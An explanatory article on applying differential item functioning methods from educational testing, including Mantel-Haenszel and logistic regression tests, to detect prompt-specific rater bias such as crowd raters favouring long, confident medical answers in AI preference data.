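# Detecting context-specific rater bias in preference data with differential item functioning methods

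## Preference data, rater bias and differential item functioning

Preference data record how raters (people or language models) judge the responses of AI systems, either by choosing the better of two or by scoring one on a scale. Developers use these judgments to train and rank AI systems. A rater can be sound on most prompts yet wrong in a consistent direction on one type. Differential item functioning (DIF) is a concept from educational testing, where statisticians use it to find questions that equally able students from two groups answer correctly at different rates. Analysts can use DIF methods to look for prompt types on which some raters judge equally good responses differently from other raters.

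Suppose a company collects 1,000 comparisons from crowd raters, ordinary people working online, and pays experts to judge the same pairs of answers. Of these pairs, 900 concern coding and 100 concern medicine. On coding, the crowd and the experts pick the same answer 810 times, and the crowd chooses the longer answer in half of the 90 disagreements. On medicine, they agree only 45 times, less often than if the crowd had flipped coins, and the crowd chooses the longer, more confident answer in 50 of the 55 disagreements. Overall agreement is 85.5%, which would satisfy most people running such a project, because the medical comparisons are too few to lower it much. This is context-specific rater bias, in which judgments consistently depart from the real quality of responses in some prompt types and not in others.

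The numbers are invented, but evidence supports the medical half of the case. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had four physicians grade the accuracy of answers that GPT-3, an early language model, gave to patients' questions. Online participants who did not know the source judged 95% of the high-accuracy answers valid, compared with 87% of the low-accuracy answers and 81% of doctors' answers. All three kinds averaged between 40 and 47 words, so length does not explain the leniency. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, which covered newer chatbots, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) found that physicians' scores clearly separated three systems, while lay raters scored all three about equally well. This evidence is weaker because five physicians and ten lay raters took part and the two groups used different scales.

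*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) tested the effect of confidence more directly, by generating answers that varied in assertiveness. People preferred the more assertive answers, and assertiveness also distorted their marking of errors. The evidence on length is less clear. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, AI replies earned higher satisfaction than clinicians' replies (3.96 against 3.05) and were almost six times as long, but satisfaction rose with length only among the clinicians' replies. The link looks stronger when language models do the judging. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that, for the same medical question and judge, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank about 1.3 places better. Some of that advantage may be deserved, because longer answers can be more complete.

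### How raters' judgments are collected and used

The most common form of preference data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses, and a record of which response the rater picked. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, takes an example from the public dataset PRISM, in which someone asked who the South African president is. An older model, Flan-T5-XXL, replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the rater preferred GPT-4's answer. That answer was more up to date, longer, and more careful in tone, and the label does not record which of these qualities the rater was rewarding.

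Collection methods differ in how much they let a rater express. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and then picks a winner, calls a tie or votes that "both are bad". *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a finer five-option scale, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Other projects ask raters to score each response separately. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), an LLM judge (a language model acting as the rater) scored every response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness.

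Scores and "both are bad" votes depend on a rater's severity, meaning how strict the rater is overall, and severity can drift. Comparisons mostly avoid this problem because a strict rater is strict about both answers in a pair, so the strictness largely cancels. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 Arena votes on pairs of models that stayed fixed from May 2023 to August 2024. In the fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both years, "both are bad" rose from 15.5% to 23.3% of votes. Over 2024, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. A preference for longer answers does not cancel in a comparison, because it favors only one of the two answers, so moving from scores to comparisons does little about the medical fault in the opening case.

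These judgments feed several things. A developer can train a reward model on them, a model that assigns each response a single score and then serves as the target when the developer trains the AI system itself. The usual recipe is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference s between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(s) / (1 + exp(s))

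Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises a response's chance to 73%. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* points out that this single score combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and the annotator's own psychology. If the medical labels favour long answers, the reward model will score long medical answers highly, and training will push the AI system to write more of them.

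Leaderboards use the same arithmetic. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site turns anonymous votes into ratings with a Bradley–Terry model and shares de-identified conversations with the companies that build the AI models. Researchers also evaluate LLM judges against human judgments. An early study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), compared LLM judges with 58 skilled labellers, mostly graduate students, and with crowd votes from the Arena. When an LLM judge is scored on its agreement with crowd votes, copying the crowd's bias raises its score.

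### Latent quality and the limits of agreement

All of this assumes that a response has some quality independent of any rater's judgment. This is usually called latent quality because nobody observes it directly. Chen and colleagues distinguish between the vote, the quality the voter perceives, and the threshold an answer must reach before the voter accepts it. Perceived quality can differ from latent quality, for example when an answer's confident tone keeps the voter from noticing a wrong dose.

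Latent quality is also hard to interpret without a stated purpose for the ratings, which statistics cannot supply. In the study by Afolabi and colleagues, the ChatGPT answers that physicians scored higher for accuracy and completeness tended to be harder for lay raters to understand. A rater who picks the plainer answer is biased if the ratings are meant to measure medical accuracy, but may be right if they are meant to measure usefulness to a patient.

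The standard check on raters is agreement. The MT-Bench study defines agreement between two types of judge as the probability that a random member of each type agrees on a randomly selected question. Agreement therefore depends on the mix of prompts the project happened to collect. In the opening case, 90% of the prompts were about coding and 10% about medicine, and the raters agreed 85.5% of the time. With equal numbers of each, the same raters with the same habits would have agreed 67.5% of the time.

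*Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the platform, reports that crowd users and experts agreed 72% to 83% of the time on a sample of its battles, while two experts agreed with each other 79.4% and 89.8% of the time. It attributes most of the gap to crowd users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. This level of agreement is reasonable for an overall ranking, but overlooked factual errors could be concentrated in one type of prompt, and a pooled percentage cannot show whether they are.

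Correcting the overall agreement rate for chance does not reveal the poor agreement on medical pairs. Cohen's kappa, a common coefficient, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. With chance agreement at 50%, the opening case has an overall kappa of (0.855 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.71, which still looks respectable, but kappa for the medical pairs alone is −0.10.

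Splitting the data by prompt type exposed the problem there only because experts had judged the same pairs. Without them, the company could compare crowd raters only with one another, and if they all pick the longer medical answer, they agree perfectly. Stanford's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, distinguishes random error from systematic error. Random error averages out as raters are added. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who repeated their comparisons after three days made the same choice only 68% of the time, and more ratings would average out much of that inconsistency. Adding raters who share a systematic error doesn't reduce it, and makes the wrong answer look more certain.

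Adding a different kind of rater helps when the new rater has different faults. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), crowd ratings of whether summaries were consistent with their source had an agreement coefficient of −0.35 with expert ratings, while ratings by the LLM judge Gemma 3 had one of 0.65. On fluency, however, the coefficients were −0.39 for the crowd and −0.38 for Gemma 3, so neither would have been much use for checking the other.

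Expert ratings are also a proxy for latent quality, usually a better one, but experts have biases too. Shekar and colleagues found that physicians rated AI answers and doctors' answers about equally when they did not know the source, but rated the AI answers lower on accuracy, strength and completeness when they knew it.

### Differential item functioning

Test designers faced a version of this problem long before language models existed. For example, a mathematics test might include a word problem about cricket scores and be given to two groups of students, of which only group 1 grew up watching cricket. If a group 1 student is more likely to solve the problem than an equally able group 2 student, the problem shows differential item functioning (DIF). Testing specialists call the baseline group (here group 1) the reference group and the group compared with it (group 2) the focal group.

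Write Y = 1 for a correct answer and θ (theta) for the trait that the test measures, here mathematical ability. A question shows DIF when, at some level of θ,

P(Y = 1 | θ, group 1) ≠ P(Y = 1 | θ, group 2)

The vertical bar means "given", so conditioning on θ restricts the comparison to students of the same ability. Since nobody observes θ, analysts hold constant an observed substitute, called the matching variable, which in testing is often the total score.

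Without that condition the comparison goes wrong in both directions. Suppose 20% of group 1 are strong students and 80% are weak, while 60% of group 2 are strong and 40% are weak. Both groups sit two questions, a plain division problem and the cricket problem, with these success rates:

| Question | Group 1, strong | Group 1, weak | Group 1, all | Group 2, strong | Group 2, weak | Group 2, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
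| Plain division | 80% | 40% | 48% | 80% | 40% | 64% |
| Cricket | 80% | 40% | 48% | 60% | 30% | 48% |

On plain division, group 2 is 16 points ahead overall, but equally able students do equally well in both groups. The gap is impact, a real difference between the groups in the trait, and the question is sound. On the cricket problem, the groups have the same overall rate even though group 2 does worse at each level of ability, because its larger share of strong students hides the DIF. Someone comparing only the overall rates would wrongly suspect the division question and miss the problem with the cricket one.

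An item can also show DIF without being unfair. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026), a review of the methods, describes a flagged item as a discrepancy that calls for inspection of the item's content and purpose. The cricket problem is a poor one because knowledge of cricket has nothing to do with mathematics. But suppose group 2's schools taught little geometry. Group 2 will do worse on a geometry question than group 1 students with the same total scores, and the analysis will flag the question. If the test is supposed to cover geometry, the question belongs there, and the mistake was to match students on one broad score when the test measures two skills. The same caution applies to a flagged group of raters, who may be responding to a part of quality that the matching variable left out.

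### Odds, logits and response curves

DIF methods mostly work with odds instead of percentages. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so an 80% chance of solving a problem means odds of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's, so a ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups. Strong students solved the cricket problem 80% of the time in group 1 and 60% in group 2, which gives odds of 4 and 1.5 and an odds ratio of 4 / 1.5 = 2.67.

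The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, so even odds are zero logits. Odds of 4 are 1.39 logits and odds of 1.5 are 0.41 logits. The difference, 0.98, is the logarithm of the ratio of the two odds, 2.67. Logits are convenient because effects add and subtract on this scale, and because the same change in logits is a smaller change in percentage points near 0% and 100%. A drop of 0.98 logits takes a student from 80% to 60%, but a student at 98% drops only to about 95%.

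Response curves show how the chance of a correct answer climbs with ability. The simplest is the Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives each question one number, its difficulty b, on the same scale as ability:

P(Y = 1) = exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b))

In logits, the probability of a correct answer is θ − b, the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. A student whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is a logit higher has a 73% chance. Plotted against ability, the probability is an S-curve that is equally steep for every question and further right for harder ones. The formula is also the Bradley–Terry formula with a question's difficulty in place of a rival response's score, which is part of why the testing methods can be adapted to pairwise preferences.

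Questions differ in how sharply they separate strong students from weak ones, and the two-parameter logistic model adds a discrimination parameter, a, for that:

P(Y = 1) = exp(a(θ − b)) / (1 + exp(a(θ − b)))

A larger a makes the curve steeper. Someone whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has an 88% chance of success when a is 2 and a 62% chance when a is 0.5.

DIF is uniform when the gap between the groups, in logits, is the same at every level of ability. One group's curve is then the other's shifted sideways, as if the question were harder for one group. DIF is non-uniform when the gap changes with ability, which happens when the question discriminates more sharply in one group. Wallin and Huang write the gap as δ + γθ, where δ is the gap at θ = 0 and γ is the difference in slope, so DIF is uniform when γ is zero and δ is not.

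The cricket problem shows non-uniform DIF because the gap between the groups is 0.98 logits among strong students and 0.44 among weak ones. If group 2's weak students had solved it 20% of the time instead of 30%, the gap would have been 0.98 logits at both levels and the DIF would have been uniform.

Group 1 stays ahead throughout. The Stanford chapter describes non-uniform DIF as curves that cross, so that each group has the advantage at some abilities, but Wallin and Huang point out that the curves need not cross within the range of abilities that matters. With δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, for instance, the gap grows from 0.1 logits at θ = −2 to 0.9 at θ = 2 and reverses only below −2.5, where a test may have almost no students. The broader definition is more useful for raters, because a crowd's preference for long medical answers might be strong when two answers are close in quality and fade when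 one of them is plainly dangerous, without ever reversing.

There are three kinds of methods for detecting DIF. Stratified methods, the best known of which is the Mantel–Haenszel procedure, group respondents into bands by matching score, compute an odds ratio within each band and pool the results. They work well for uniform DIF but can miss a gap that changes sign from band to band. Logistic regression predicts the response from the matching score, the group and the product of the two. The group term detects uniform DIF, and the product term detects non-uniform DIF. Item response models estimate the latent trait and the response curves together, then test whether an item's parameters differ between groups. This requires an anchor, which is an item assumed to be free of bias, to put the groups on a common scale. The other two kinds of methods use the matching score to make the groups comparable,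 and biased items within that score can distort the comparison.

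## How a test analysis carries over to preference judgments

A DIF analysis of a test compares how two groups of students with the same ability answer a question. In preference data, the AI response takes the student's place because ratings should measure its quality. The prompt type takes the question's place, and the groups are groups of raters, such as crowd workers and experts. The analysis compares how these groups rate responses of the same quality to the same type of prompt.

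The analogy is not exact, because a student has both the ability and the group membership, while in preference data the quality belongs to the response and the group membership to the rater. Groups of students often differ in ability, and the analysis has to remove this impact. There is no impact to remove when crowd workers and experts judge the same responses, but there can be when they judge different ones, for instance because the company sends only the hardest medical cases to experts.

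### Comparing rater groups and comparing prompt types

The data form a three-way table of quality, prompt type and rater group. Here is one layer of such a table, with invented numbers, for responses of middling quality that raters either accept or reject:

| Share accepted | Coding | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 60% | 75% |
| Experts | 60% | 50% |

An analyst can hold the prompt type constant and compare the rater groups. The crowd and the experts accept coding answers equally often, but the crowd is 1.10 logits more lenient on medical ones. This is ordinary DIF, where medicine plays the role of the faulty test question.

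The analyst can also hold the rater constant and compare prompt types. The crowd is 0.69 logits more lenient on medicine than on coding. A change like this in a rater's behavior when quality is equal is called differential rater functioning (DRF). *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) gives the traditional example from education, where analysts check whether judges are biased toward some subgroups of examinees.

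Comparing rater groups cannot reveal a fault that both groups share, or show whether the crowd is too lenient or the experts too strict. Comparing prompt types can reveal a shared fault, but only if "middling" answers are equally good in coding and medicine. If the middling medical answers are better, even an unbiased rater should accept more of them.

From coding to medicine, the crowd's value rises by 0.69 logits and the experts' falls by 0.41, a difference of 1.10. If both groups are equally sensitive to quality, misaligned quality scales would shift both by the same amount and would not affect that difference.

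When raters score several criteria, such as accuracy and honesty, each criterion, rather than each prompt type, can be treated as a test question. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models answer ten survey questions about how hateful social media comments were. They used a many-facet Rasch model with a term for each pairing of language model and survey question, which adjusts the language model's overall severity for that question. All nine language models applied the general "hate speech" label more readily than their overall severity predicted, and most were stricter than predicted about dehumanization, violence and genocide.

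### The Bradley–Terry model

Accepting or rejecting concerns one response at a time. For pairs, reward models and leaderboards use the Bradley–Terry model, which goes back to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952, according to a survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Each response has a positive strength, and its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths added together. A response of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. Writing q for the logarithm of the strength turns this into the earlier formula, here in logits:

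logit P(A preferred to B) = q_A − q_B

Differences on the logit scale add up. If A beats B 70% of the time (0.85 logits) and B beats C 60% of the time (0.41 logits), A is 1.25 logits above C and should beat it 78% of the time. Analysts can therefore place many responses on one scale without comparing every pair.

Real preferences can break this rule. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, points out that choices can be circular when different aspects of the objects decide different comparisons. A rater might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity, and C to A for length, and no set of q values can reproduce that pattern.

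The model also determines only the differences between q values, so adding 5 to every q changes no prediction. As Cattelan notes, two people can make identical choices even if one likes all the options and the other dislikes them all. She adds that analysts can combine two separate comparison studies only if the studies share at least one object. This is a problem across prompt types because raters don't compare a coding answer with a medical one. Leaderboards avoid it by treating the AI system as the object, since the same system answers both kinds of prompt. A reward model puts every response on one scale, but it is trained only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, and those comparisons don't determine how far apart the coding and medical scores should be.

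### Why strictness cancels

In this model, a rater's severity α lowers the perceived merit of both responses in a pair, so it drops out of the difference:

(q_A − α) − (q_B − α) = q_A − q_B

Bramley (2007), in *Paired comparison methods*, lists this property first among the advantages of using pairs to compare standards between British exam boards. In *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012), 23 teachers and examiners compared geography essays, which produced a rank order of 564 essays with a reliability of 0.97. Whitehouse and Pollitt consider individual judges' bias unimportant as long as the judges can use shared criteria to perceive differences in quality. A group of raters that prefers long medical answers doesn't meet this condition if the criterion is accuracy.

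Strictness that changes with the prompt type also cancels. If a rater is stricter by an extra amount β on medicine, both medical answers in a pair lose β, so it drops out of the comparison along with α. The crowd's leniency toward medicine in the table above would not show up if the crowd were choosing the better of two medical answers. This doesn't matter for ranking answers, but a company that needs to know whether an answer is good enough to show a patient would have to collect scores as well.

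A bias survives the subtraction only if it attaches to something on which the two responses differ. If A is longer and the rater gives longer answers a bonus δ, then

(q_A − α + δ) − (q_B − α) = q_A − q_B + δ

The same goes for an answer's position on the screen, whether it flatters the user, and who wrote it. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 chose responses from OpenAI's own models 12 percentage points more often than people did. Not every judge has every bias. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in three LLM judges but none in a fourth, Skywork.

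A rater's characteristics follow the same rule. Cattelan analyzed the choices of 303 Vienna students who compared six universities for a semester abroad. A student's age cannot enter such a model on its own, because it is the same for both universities in a pair. Knowledge of Italian can enter because it is relevant to Milan but not to the other universities. In her fitted model, a student who doesn't know Italian picks Milan over an otherwise equally attractive university 44% of the time, compared with 80% for a student who does (some students expressed no preference).

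### Orienting each pair

To find such a bonus, the analyst has to record each choice in terms of the suspected feature. In the opening case, the crowd and the experts disagreed on 55 medical pairs. The crowd picked the longer answer in 50 of them, and the experts picked it in the other 5. Suppose the longer answer came first in half of the pairs, and the data file records only whether the first answer won. Both groups will then have picked the first answer about half the time, and the file won't show the bias. If the analyst instead sets Y = 1 when the longer answer wins, the data will show the difference of 50 against 5.

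*How are standard maintaining activities based on comparative judgement affected by mismarking* describes a precedent from exam research, in which judges compare scripts from two forms of an exam. Logistic regression on their decisions then estimates the difference in difficulty between the forms. The recommended design includes some pairs in which the first form's script has a much higher mark and others in which the second form's script does. Including both kinds of pairs is just as important when studying raters.

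An analyst who suspects several features can enter each as a difference, such as the length of A minus the length of B. Swapping A and B then reverses every sign, so it doesn't matter which response is called A. The analyst must name the features beforehand, because a bias toward an unrecorded feature will look like noise or a difference in quality.

### A model with two kinds of bias

Let d be the quality of the longer answer minus the quality of the shorter one, so d is negative when the shorter answer is better. The model is

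logit P(Y = 1) = (a + γ)d + δ

Here a is an unbiased rater's sensitivity to quality, while γ and δ can differ for each combination of rater group and prompt type. δ is a directional bias that favors the longer answer when positive and the shorter one when negative. γ is the difference in sensitivity from an unbiased rater, so a rater with negative γ notices less of the difference in quality, and one whose a + γ is zero ignores quality. The gap between a rater and an unbiased one is δ + γd, where d is the difference in quality. Wallin and Huang use the same expression for test questions, with ability in place of d.

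With a = 1, the model gives these chances that the longer answer wins:

| Rater | Shorter answer better (d = −2) | Equal quality (d = 0) | Longer answer better (d = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Favors length (δ = 1) | 27% | 73% | 95% |
| Less sensitive (γ = −0.5) | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| Both faults | 50% | 73% | 88% |

If the shorter answer were better by two units in every medical pair, a rater who favored length and a rater who was less sensitive to quality would both choose the longer answer 27% of the time. If the longer answer were always better by two units, a rater with both faults would choose it 88% of the time, the same as an unbiased rater. To separate the length bias (δ) from the change in sensitivity (γ), analysts need some pairs where the shorter answer is better and some where the longer one is.

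Bias is context-specific when δ or γ differs between prompt types. If a crowd has δ = 0.5 on both coding and medicine, it prefers longer responses in general, and the same correction would work for both. If δ is 0 on coding and 1 on medicine, only the medicine judgments need correcting.

Two things can look like such a difference, and the first is variation in the size of the feature. Suppose a rater favors the longer answer by 0.5 logits for every extra 100 words, whatever the topic. If the answers differ by 40 words in coding pairs and by 200 in medical pairs, δ will be 0.2 for coding and 1.0 for medicine, even though the rater treats length the same way in both. Using the difference in word count, instead of only recording which answer is longer, removes this artifact if the rater's preference grows in proportion to that difference.

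The other concerns γ. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, multiply the quality difference d by a separate sensitivity for each LLM judge. They prove that comparisons determine these sensitivities only up to a common scale, because doubling every quality difference and halving every sensitivity leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A crowd that seems half as sensitive on medicine as on coding may therefore be judging medical answers that are closer in quality. Comparing the crowd with experts on the same pairs avoids this ambiguity because d is the same for both groups, but comparing the crowd's medical judgments with its coding judgments requires an outside measure of d.

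The parts of this equation appear in separate published models. Xu and colleagues let sensitivity vary by judge but not by prompt. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) includes a Bradley–Terry model whose position bias varies with the prompt but not with the rater. Detecting context-specific rater bias requires a model in which bias can vary with both the rater and the prompt.

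Even the combined model may be too simple. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) notes that standard models treat the advantage of playing white in chess as constant, though stronger players may exploit it better. Similarly, a rater's preference for longer answers could depend on how good both answers are. The term d cannot capture this because it is only the difference between them.

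### DIF with AI models as examinees

Most uses of DIF in AI research address a different problem. Sachdeva and Boudol distinguish language models that take a test from those that judge other models' outputs and those that rate text written by people. When a language model takes the test, it is in the student's position, an answer key determines which answers are correct, and DIF analysis flags a question instead of a rater. Stanford's textbook gives the example of a mathematics benchmark with formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language. If proprietary models handle LaTeX better than open-source models of equal mathematical ability, the questions with LaTeX formulas show DIF.

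Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, used DIF to check translations. They gave 102 language models the same 250 mathematics questions in 11 languages and ranked the questions by difficulty in each. The standard deviation of a question's rank across languages averaged 48.5 places, ranging from 2.8 for the steadiest question to 91.8 for the least steady. Their DIF analysis used the steadiest quarter of the questions as the anchor and traced the instability to particular questions rather than whole languages.

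Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, made people the reference group and chatbots the focal group. They used a 22-question chemistry test taken by 931 students and a 40-question section of a university entrance exam taken by more than 4,800 people. Six chatbots took each test 20 times. The study matched people and chatbots on the rest score, which is the number of correct answers on all the other questions. Logistic regression flagged ten questions on each test. Two chemistry specialists found that the chatbots did relatively well on questions where students tend to fall for a common misconception, and relatively badly on questions that relied on diagrams or long calculations.

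As a check, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random samples of students 50 times, so that any flag would be a false alarm. Logistic regression flagged no questions on the entrance exam. On the chemistry test, it flagged three questions in at least 8 of the 50 samples, and all three correlated very weakly with the rest of the test. The researchers therefore recommend screening out such questions first. A remaining weakness is that the 120 chatbot "students" were repeated runs of six systems, which vary less than 120 separate people would.

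The study also shows how easily the direction of an effect can be reversed by mistake. The Mantel–Haenszel procedure flagged all 20 questions that logistic regression flagged, but in the opposite direction every time. A reversed label is a more likely explanation for this than a disagreement between the methods, which is how Zeinfeld and colleagues interpret it. On chemistry question 16, the chatbots scored 92% and the students 43%, and the two groups had similar overall scores, yet the Mantel–Haenszel results list the question as one that put the chatbots at a disadvantage. The same mistake in preference data would make a preference for long answers look like a preference for short ones, so it is worth checking the sign of δ against the raw choices.

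The rest score has no ready counterpart when an AI response is being measured. A student's answers to the 21 other chemistry questions together indicate ability, but a response to a medical prompt often appears in only one comparison, so an estimate of its quality has to come from another source.

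## Mantel-Haenszel and logistic regression tests, worked on preference counts

Suppose specialists have graded every response, and an analyst uses the grades to sort preference pairs into three strata, according to whether the longer response is worse than, as good as, or better than the shorter one. The analyst wants to know whether crowd raters pick the longer response more often than experts do when the difference in quality is the same, and whether that gap is wider on medical prompts than on coding prompts. The table below gives invented counts of how often each group picked the longer response, out of the 100 judgments it made in each stratum for each prompt type.

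| Longer response wins | Longer is worse | Equal quality | Longer is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, crowd | 40 | 65 | 88 |
| Medicine, experts | 20 | 45 | 75 |
| Coding, crowd | 22 | 47 | 76 |
| Coding, experts | 20 | 45 | 75 |

Both groups choose the longer response more often when it is the better one. On medicine, the crowd chooses it 20, 20 and 13 more times than the experts do, while on coding the gaps are 2, 2 and 1. The experts pick the longer response in 45% of equal pairs, so they may slightly prefer shorter ones. A DIF analysis treats any such preference as the baseline for measuring the crowd.

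### The Mantel-Haenszel procedure

Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published this procedure in 1959 for studies of disease, and Paul Holland and Dorothy Thayer adapted it to test questions in the 1980s. It begins with a two-by-two table for each stratum. For medical pairs where the longer response is worse, the table is:

| | Longer wins | Shorter wins |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd | A = 40 | B = 60 |
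| Experts | C = 20 | D = 80 |

The crowd-to-expert odds ratio in this stratum is AD / BC = 3,200 / 1,200 = 2.67. The same calculation gives 2.27 for equal pairs and 2.44 for pairs where the longer response is better. To pool the strata, the procedure divides each product by the number of judgments in its stratum, N, and adds up the results before taking the ratio:

pooled odds ratio = Σ(AD / N) / Σ(BC / N)

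N is 200 in every stratum and cancels out, so the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is (3,200 + 3,575 + 2,200) / (1,200 + 1,575 + 900) = 8,975 / 3,675 = 2.44. This is an average of the three strata's odds ratios, weighted by BC / N, so strata with few judgments count for less.

The strata are needed even when both groups judged the same mix of pairs, because odds ratios shrink toward 1 when they combine pairs of very different quality. Without strata, the crowd chose the longer response 193 times out of 300 and the experts 140 times, which gives an odds ratio of only 2.06. The shrinkage depends on how widely quality varies, so unstratified ratios for medicine and coding could differ merely because the medical pairs vary more.

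The test statistic compares the crowd's actual choices with the number expected if the groups behaved alike. In the first stratum the longer response won 60 times in all, so the crowd's expected share is 30, and it actually chose the longer response 40 times. The excess is 10 in the first stratum, 10 in the second and 6.5 in the third. The statistic is

χ² = (|total excess| − 0.5)² / total variance

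where each stratum contributes a variance of (A+B)(C+D)(A+C)(B+D) / (N²(N − 1)). The 0.5 is a small correction for working with whole numbers. On medicine the total excess is 26.5 and the total variance is 30.6, so χ² = 26² / 30.6 = 22.1. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce 22.1 about three times in a million. On coding the pooled odds ratio is 6,245 / 5,745 = 1.09 and χ² is 0.13, which is no evidence of a difference.

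### The ETS size categories

With enough judgments, even a trivial gap becomes significant, so testing organizations also classify DIF by size. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American test publisher, converts the pooled odds ratio to its delta scale of question difficulty:

delta = −2.35 × ln(odds ratio of reference group to focal group)

If the experts are the reference group and the crowd is the focal group, the reference-to-focal ratio on medicine is 1 / 2.44 = 0.41. Its logarithm is −0.89, so delta is +2.10. On a test, a positive delta means the question favors the focal group. Here it means the crowd picks the longer response more often than the experts do. On coding, delta is +0.20.

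Zieky (2003), in *A DIF Primer*, gives the rules that ETS uses to sort questions into three categories:

| Category | Rule |
|---|---|
| A (little or none) | Delta is not significantly different from 0, or its absolute value is below 1.0 |
| B (small to moderate) | Everything that is neither A nor C |
| C (largest) | The absolute value of delta is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1.0 |

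*Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) converts the limits of 1.0 and 1.5 into odds ratios of 1.53 and 1.89. If one group has a 50% chance of success, the other group's chance is about 39% at the first ratio and about 35% at the second.

Coding clearly belongs in category A. The medical delta exceeds the 1.5 limit, but category C also requires a delta significantly greater than 1.0. The usual large-sample formula gives the medical delta a standard error of 0.44, so the estimate is 2.5 standard errors above 1.0 and medicine belongs in category C.

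This second condition makes category C hard to reach. With a standard error of 0.44, an estimate must be at least 1.73 to be significantly greater than 1.0 in a one-sided test at the 5% level, so a delta of 1.6 would count only as B. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that the rule for category C often has low detection rates even when samples are large. A project that investigated only its category C prompt types would therefore miss some large biases.

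### Comparing the two prompt types

Deltas of 1.8 and 1.6 are practically the same but could fall into different categories, so finding medicine in category C and coding in category A doesn't establish that the crowd behaves differently on the two. The context-specific effect is the contrast between their odds ratios, so the analyst has to compare those directly.

The pooled odds ratios are 2.44 for medicine and 1.09 for coding, a ratio of 2.25. In logits, the gap between crowd and experts is 0.89 (standard error 0.188) on medicine and 0.08 (standard error 0.183) on coding, a difference of 0.81. If the two sets of judgments are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.188² + 0.183²) = 0.26. The difference is therefore 3.1 standard errors from zero (p = 0.002), and the 95% interval for the ratio of odds ratios runs from 1.3 to 3.8. The crowd's extra preference for long answers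 on medicine is real in these data, but its size is uncertain.

When both groups have judged the same pairs, the analyst can make each pair its own stratum, which holds quality constant without measuring it. If each pair has one crowd judgment and one expert judgment, pairs on which the two agree add nothing to either sum in the formula. The pooled odds ratio is then the number of pairs where only the crowd chose the longer response, divided by the number where only the experts did. In the opening case, those counts were 50 and 5 for medical pairs, which gives an odds ratio of 10. For coding pairs, the 90 disagreements split evenly, so the ratio is 1. This shortcut can't show whether the gap between the groups depends on quality.

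### The logistic regression version

Hariharan Swaminathan and Jane Rogers proposed logistic regression for detecting DIF in 1990. For preference pairs, let d be the difference in quality, coded −1, 0 and 1 for the three strata, and let G be 1 for the crowd and 0 for the experts:

logit P(Y = 1) = β0 + β1·d + β2·G + β3·d·G

As before, Y = 1 means that the longer response wins. The coefficient β1 is the experts' sensitivity to quality. The coefficient β2 is the crowd's extra preference for the longer response when the two are equally good, and β3 is the crowd's extra sensitivity to quality, which is negative if the crowd is less sensitive than the experts. β2 and β3 correspond to δ and γ in the earlier model of two kinds of bias, except that they are measured relative to the experts instead of an unbiased rater.

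The tests compare nested models, meaning that one model is the other with some terms removed. The analyst fits both, takes the difference in their log-likelihoods (a measure of how well each model predicts the data) and doubles it. A large result means that the removed terms mattered. As Cichrová and colleagues lay them out, there are three comparisons:

| Test | Terms removed | 5% cut-off | Medicine | Coding |
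|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any DIF | β2 and β3 | 5.99 | 23.5 | 0.2 |
| Uniform DIF | β2, with β3 already set to 0 | 3.84 | 23.4 | 0.2 |
| Non-uniform DIF | β3 | 3.84 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

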